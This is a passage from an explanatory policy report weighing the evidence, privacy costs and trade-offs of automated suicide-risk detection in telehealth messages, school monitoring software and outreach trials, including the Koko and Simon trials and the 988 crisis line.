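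Milder steps can also start on weaker evidence. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* describes a program that checks whether people are still distressed, offers them crisis services and talks through their reasons for not using them. It was triggered by a survey rating of suicidal intent, not a text classifier. The developers set the trigger lower than in earlier studies because a message is less of a burden than contact with a clinician, and they limited it to once a day.

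A flag can also change the order in which staff read messages, without disclosing them to anyone new. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes software that a large American telehealth provider used to find patients' messages about suicidal thoughts, violence, self-harm or domestic violence. In October 2022 it processed 102,471 messages with a sensitivity of 98% and a precision of 66%. The typical wait before a crisis specialist assessed a message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. The system intruded little on patients' privacy, because they had written to the provider wanting a reply. These figures don't show whether patients fared better.

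### Trained reviewers, with police as a last resort

Any step beyond an automatic offer needs people. Littleton Public Schools in Colorado pays a full-time employee to investigate alerts, according to EdTech Magazine's *How Digital Monitoring Became One School District’s Warning System* (2025). The district had lost six students to suicide in four years and considers the monitoring valuable. Many districts have no staff to spare for this work. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, told The Independent that issuing more alerts will not improve suicide prevention if a school lacks counsellors. The work can also traumatise the people who do it, as Scott and colleagues note of moderators who read traumatic material all day.

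A last-resort rule would let staff call the police only if someone appears to be in immediate danger and no counsellor, safe relative or crisis service can reach them in time. Some schools forward weekend alerts to the police because that is often the fastest way to get someone to the student. Ending this practice is safe only if the district pays someone to be on call, and even then it could delay help by minutes in an emergency. A district that can't afford on-call staff could scan only when staff are working, and tell families clearly that it does so.

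### Deletion dates, published errors and appeals

Deletion dates limit what a leak can expose. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle raised about 120 alerts a month, and staff judged nearly 80 of them to be non-issues. At that rate, a district that kept every alert would accumulate nearly 2,400 dismissed ones over 30 months of school, many of them containing students' private writing. If it deleted each dismissed alert after 30 days, it would hold fewer than 80 at a time. Confirmed cases need to be kept longer because a counsellor may have to follow them up, and some laws set a minimum retention period.

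Published error rates would let parents and schools compare products. Precision alone would mislead them, because it is higher where real disclosures are more common. Useful reporting would also include estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and the number of flags that led to a conversation, an alert to a parent or a police visit. Vendors have a commercial reason not to volunteer this information, so buyers would have to require it in their contracts.

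An appeal lets the poster correct a flag that staff might otherwise hold against them later. The operator would have to tell the poster what the software flagged and who heard about it, remove mistaken flags from its records and inform everyone who received them. Posters know things that reviewers don't, such as when they wrote a flagged poem. Appeals would take staff time, but they would also help a district learn about its false positives.

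### Whether outreach after detection helps

All of these measures reduce the harm of detection, but there is little controlled evidence that detection does any good.

The most direct test took place on Koko, a mental-health app. Jaroszewski and colleagues randomly assigned users whose posts a classifier had identified as signs of a crisis. Everyone could get referrals to crisis services, and one group also received short automated messages about common reasons for not using them. That group was 23% more likely to report, a few hours later, that they had used a crisis service. The response was inexpensive and involved no third party, but the benefit was self-reported, and nobody knows whether it prevented any deaths. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, the plan for a Dutch trial modelled on the Koko test, describes the approach.

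A much larger trial had discouraging results. In *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, Simon, Shortreed and colleagues randomised 18,882 American outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. One group received only usual care, a second was also offered care management, in which staff reached out to patients, and a third was also offered online training in coping skills such as paced breathing.

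Psychiatric News (2022) reports that over 18 months, 3.10% of the usual-care group harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 3.27% of those offered care management and 3.92% of those offered skills training. The difference between skills training (206 people) and usual care (162) is probably not due to chance. Only 31% of patients accepted care management, and only 39% accepted skills training.

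These patients were already in care, so people with no doctor might gain more from an offer. Even so, the result suggests that a remote offer of help could do harm. It also weakens the case for accepting low precision, since the simulation by Ross and colleagues assumed that follow-up calls cut suicide attempts by 17%.

Studies of people identified online are small. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review of 24 studies, includes only three on outreach messages to people whose online contributions suggested a risk, with samples of 116 to 1,403. If 1,403 people were split into two equal groups with the usual-care rate above, about 22 in each would harm themselves. A programme that prevented a quarter of those cases would lower the count in its group by five or six, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

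Researchers have also run trials on RallyPoint, a social network for American service members and veterans. *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 1)* (2023) is the registration for a trial that encourages members to reply to posts an algorithm has flagged. Syfrah, a site that reproduces trial records, lists 29 participants for a companion trial of professional outreach.

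The closest evidence on school monitoring is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, the study behind the vendor's claim of a 26% lower suicide rate. It compares 65 counties where schools used the software continuously with 1,236 others. Suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, which partly addresses the concern that the counties already differed. The gap appeared in 2021 and 2022 and remained after adjustment for demographics and region.

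Those counties may still have responded to the pandemic differently, for instance by hiring more counsellors. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. If half of a county's young people attended schools with the software, suicides among them would have had to fall by about 53% to produce that difference. GoGuardian (2025) promotes the result on its website with a footnote that begins "We analyzed", so the vendor has an interest in the finding.

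Some encouraging evidence supports help that people seek for themselves, which requires no scanning. Americans can call or text the national crisis line, 988. PBS News' *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (2026) reports that in the line's first two and a half years, suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 23 were 11% below projections, or nearly 4,400 fewer. AJMC (2026) notes that other programmes may account for part of this, and that funding falls short of demand in nearly half the states. An operator that refers more people to the line adds to that demand, so helping to fund it could do as much good as a better classifier.

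### Where safeguards conflict

An operator can't simply adopt every safeguard, because some of them undermine others.

| Safeguard | What it makes worse | A partial way round |
|---|---|---|
| Human review to cut false alarms | A stranger reads the conversation | Ask the poster first, or tell them before anyone reads it |
| Processing on the device | Nobody can check a flag or count errors | Let the poster choose to send the passage |
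| Quick deletion | The poster loses the evidence for an appeal | Give the poster a copy and keep only totals |
| Telling the poster about a flag | An abuser who checks the phone may see it | Ask within the conversation and send no email |
| A purpose limited to suicide | The operator may alert an abusive parent | Detect abuse too, but only to choose a safe recipient |
| Publishing the rate of missed cases | Someone has to read unflagged text | Use invented or donated messages |

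Finding the people a classifier misses requires reading far more private conversations than checking its flags does. In the earlier example of a million users, the 988,665 people whom the classifier does not flag include 150 whom it misses, or about one in 6,600. To find ten of them, reviewers would have to read the conversations of roughly 66,000 people, nearly six times as many as they read when checking the flags. Testing with invented messages avoids this intrusion, but it shows only how well the software detects what testers imagine people would write.

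Letting each poster decide whether to send a flagged passage to a human reviewer would end uninvited reading by reviewers. It would also leave out everyone who declines, and people who believe they are a burden on others may be the most likely to decline.
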